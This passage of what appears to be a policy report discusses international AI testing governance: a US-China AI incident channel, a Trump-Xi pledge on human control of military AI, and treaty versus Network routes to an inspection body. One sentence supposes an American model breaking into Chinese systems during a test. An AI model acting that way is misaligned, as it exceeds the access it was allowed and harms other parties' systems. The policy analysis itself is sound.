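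Neither passage defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one, or mentions testing. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, wrote that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details. It also covered a planned memorandum on communication between the two militaries in a crisis, which is separate from the AI channel. Wu noted that some experts still valued such steps because working groups could keep problems from escalating.

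Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A week later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. As Bessent described it, the agreement covered military decisions, not the testing of civilian models before release.

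The incident channel is the more useful of the two for an evaluation body. If an American model broke into Chinese systems during a test, American officials would need to explain quickly that it was an accident. To do that well, the two governments would have to agree on what information to send, and a shared incident form would be a modest first step towards shared evidence. Participants at the July meeting described by Tanner and colleagues doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much without US-Chinese cooperation on specific problems, such as how to respond to incidents with open-weight models. The incident channel could be a place to begin that cooperation.

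#### Starting without one or both of them

Belfield expected an AI agency to consist of the US and its allies, because rivalry, Chinese objections to chip export controls and fears of espionage would probably keep China out. By September 2026 the US was also holding back, and the leaders whom Zeff and colleagues interviewed considered it reluctant to address the risks. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, complained of hearing the American president say that only beating China mattered.

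A body without the United States or China would represent about a tenth of the computing power in the UN panel's figures. It could not inspect the places where developers train most frontier models or stop an unsafe race between the two countries. It could still compare its members' institutes and test models once they were on sale. It could also examine open-weight models, which Chinese developers release in large numbers, without China's permission.

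If the body waited for the US and China to join before starting, either country could block work that does not need them. But if it started without them, the founders might write rules that suit only themselves, and the US and China might then refuse to join. Keeping a seat open for observers and promising to review the rules when a major AI power joins would reduce this risk. China may be harder to bring in later because it now has its own World AI Cooperation Organization to build up.

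### A treaty, or growth from the Network?

Belfield proposed that governments create an inspection agency in five phases, beginning with the testing institutes and the summits. Governments have made uneven progress since 2024.

| Belfield's phase | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Testing institutes evaluate the next generation of models | Some do so regularly, mostly by consent |
| The Network shares data and tests together | Shared methods and three joint exercises, but no general exchange of results on unreleased models |
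| Summits agree on safeguards and risk thresholds | No shared thresholds |
| A body checks whether companies and states comply | Nonprofits track some promises; no international body does |
| Inspectors audit data centres | Not started |

The phases were supposed to build on one another, but progress stalled at the third. At Seoul, governments planned to work on shared thresholds before the Paris summit, but each developer still sets its own. Without shared thresholds, a body in the fourth phase could check whether a company had published a document, but not whether its model was too dangerous by any agreed measure.

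Building the body from the existing Network has clear advantages. The institutes know one another, have already found many of the faults that make results differ, and can begin new work without a parliamentary vote. The US is a member and might stay in a body that only compared measurements. A permanent secretariat of five or ten people, with a presidency that rotates among members every two years as at FATF, would add little to what governments have already accepted.

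The same route offers no obvious way to get legal rights. The Network has grown by avoiding anything its members might refuse, and they would be most likely to refuse inspection. China is also not a member, and it might see an agency that grew out of a group made up mostly of American allies as an American project, however open the agency's rules were.

A treaty could give the body legal powers and fixed contributions, and protect it when ministers change. It would be slow to negotiate, and governments might write today's tests into a text that is hard to amend. To avoid locking in those tests, the treaty could cover only lasting duties, such as paying contributions, reporting serious incidents and granting access to certain models, and leave test methods and thresholds to technical staff. A treaty would still not bind countries that stayed out, and the United States could join a formal treaty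 only with the support of two-thirds of the senators voting.

The two routes can be combined, as they were at the Bureau of Weights and Measures. The Metre Convention gave the Bureau its legal basis and budget. More than a century later, in 1999, the directors of the national institutes signed an arrangement on recognising certificates, which is not a treaty. For AI, the institutes could sign a recognition arrangement first, covering a few well-understood tests, and governments could add a short treaty on access once they had seen whether the results agreed.

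The September call's supporters would probably accept the arrangement, since it would require little of them and they have already asked for common standards. Japan and the UK, which signed the Paris Call but did not back the September call at its launch, are plausible partners because their institutes have led joint exercises. Persuading states to accept the access treaty would be much harder. The treaty would achieve little without the US, which would have to pass a law like the one Microsoft proposes first, or at least at the same time, because a government can't promise other countries access to models that it has no legal right to examine itself.
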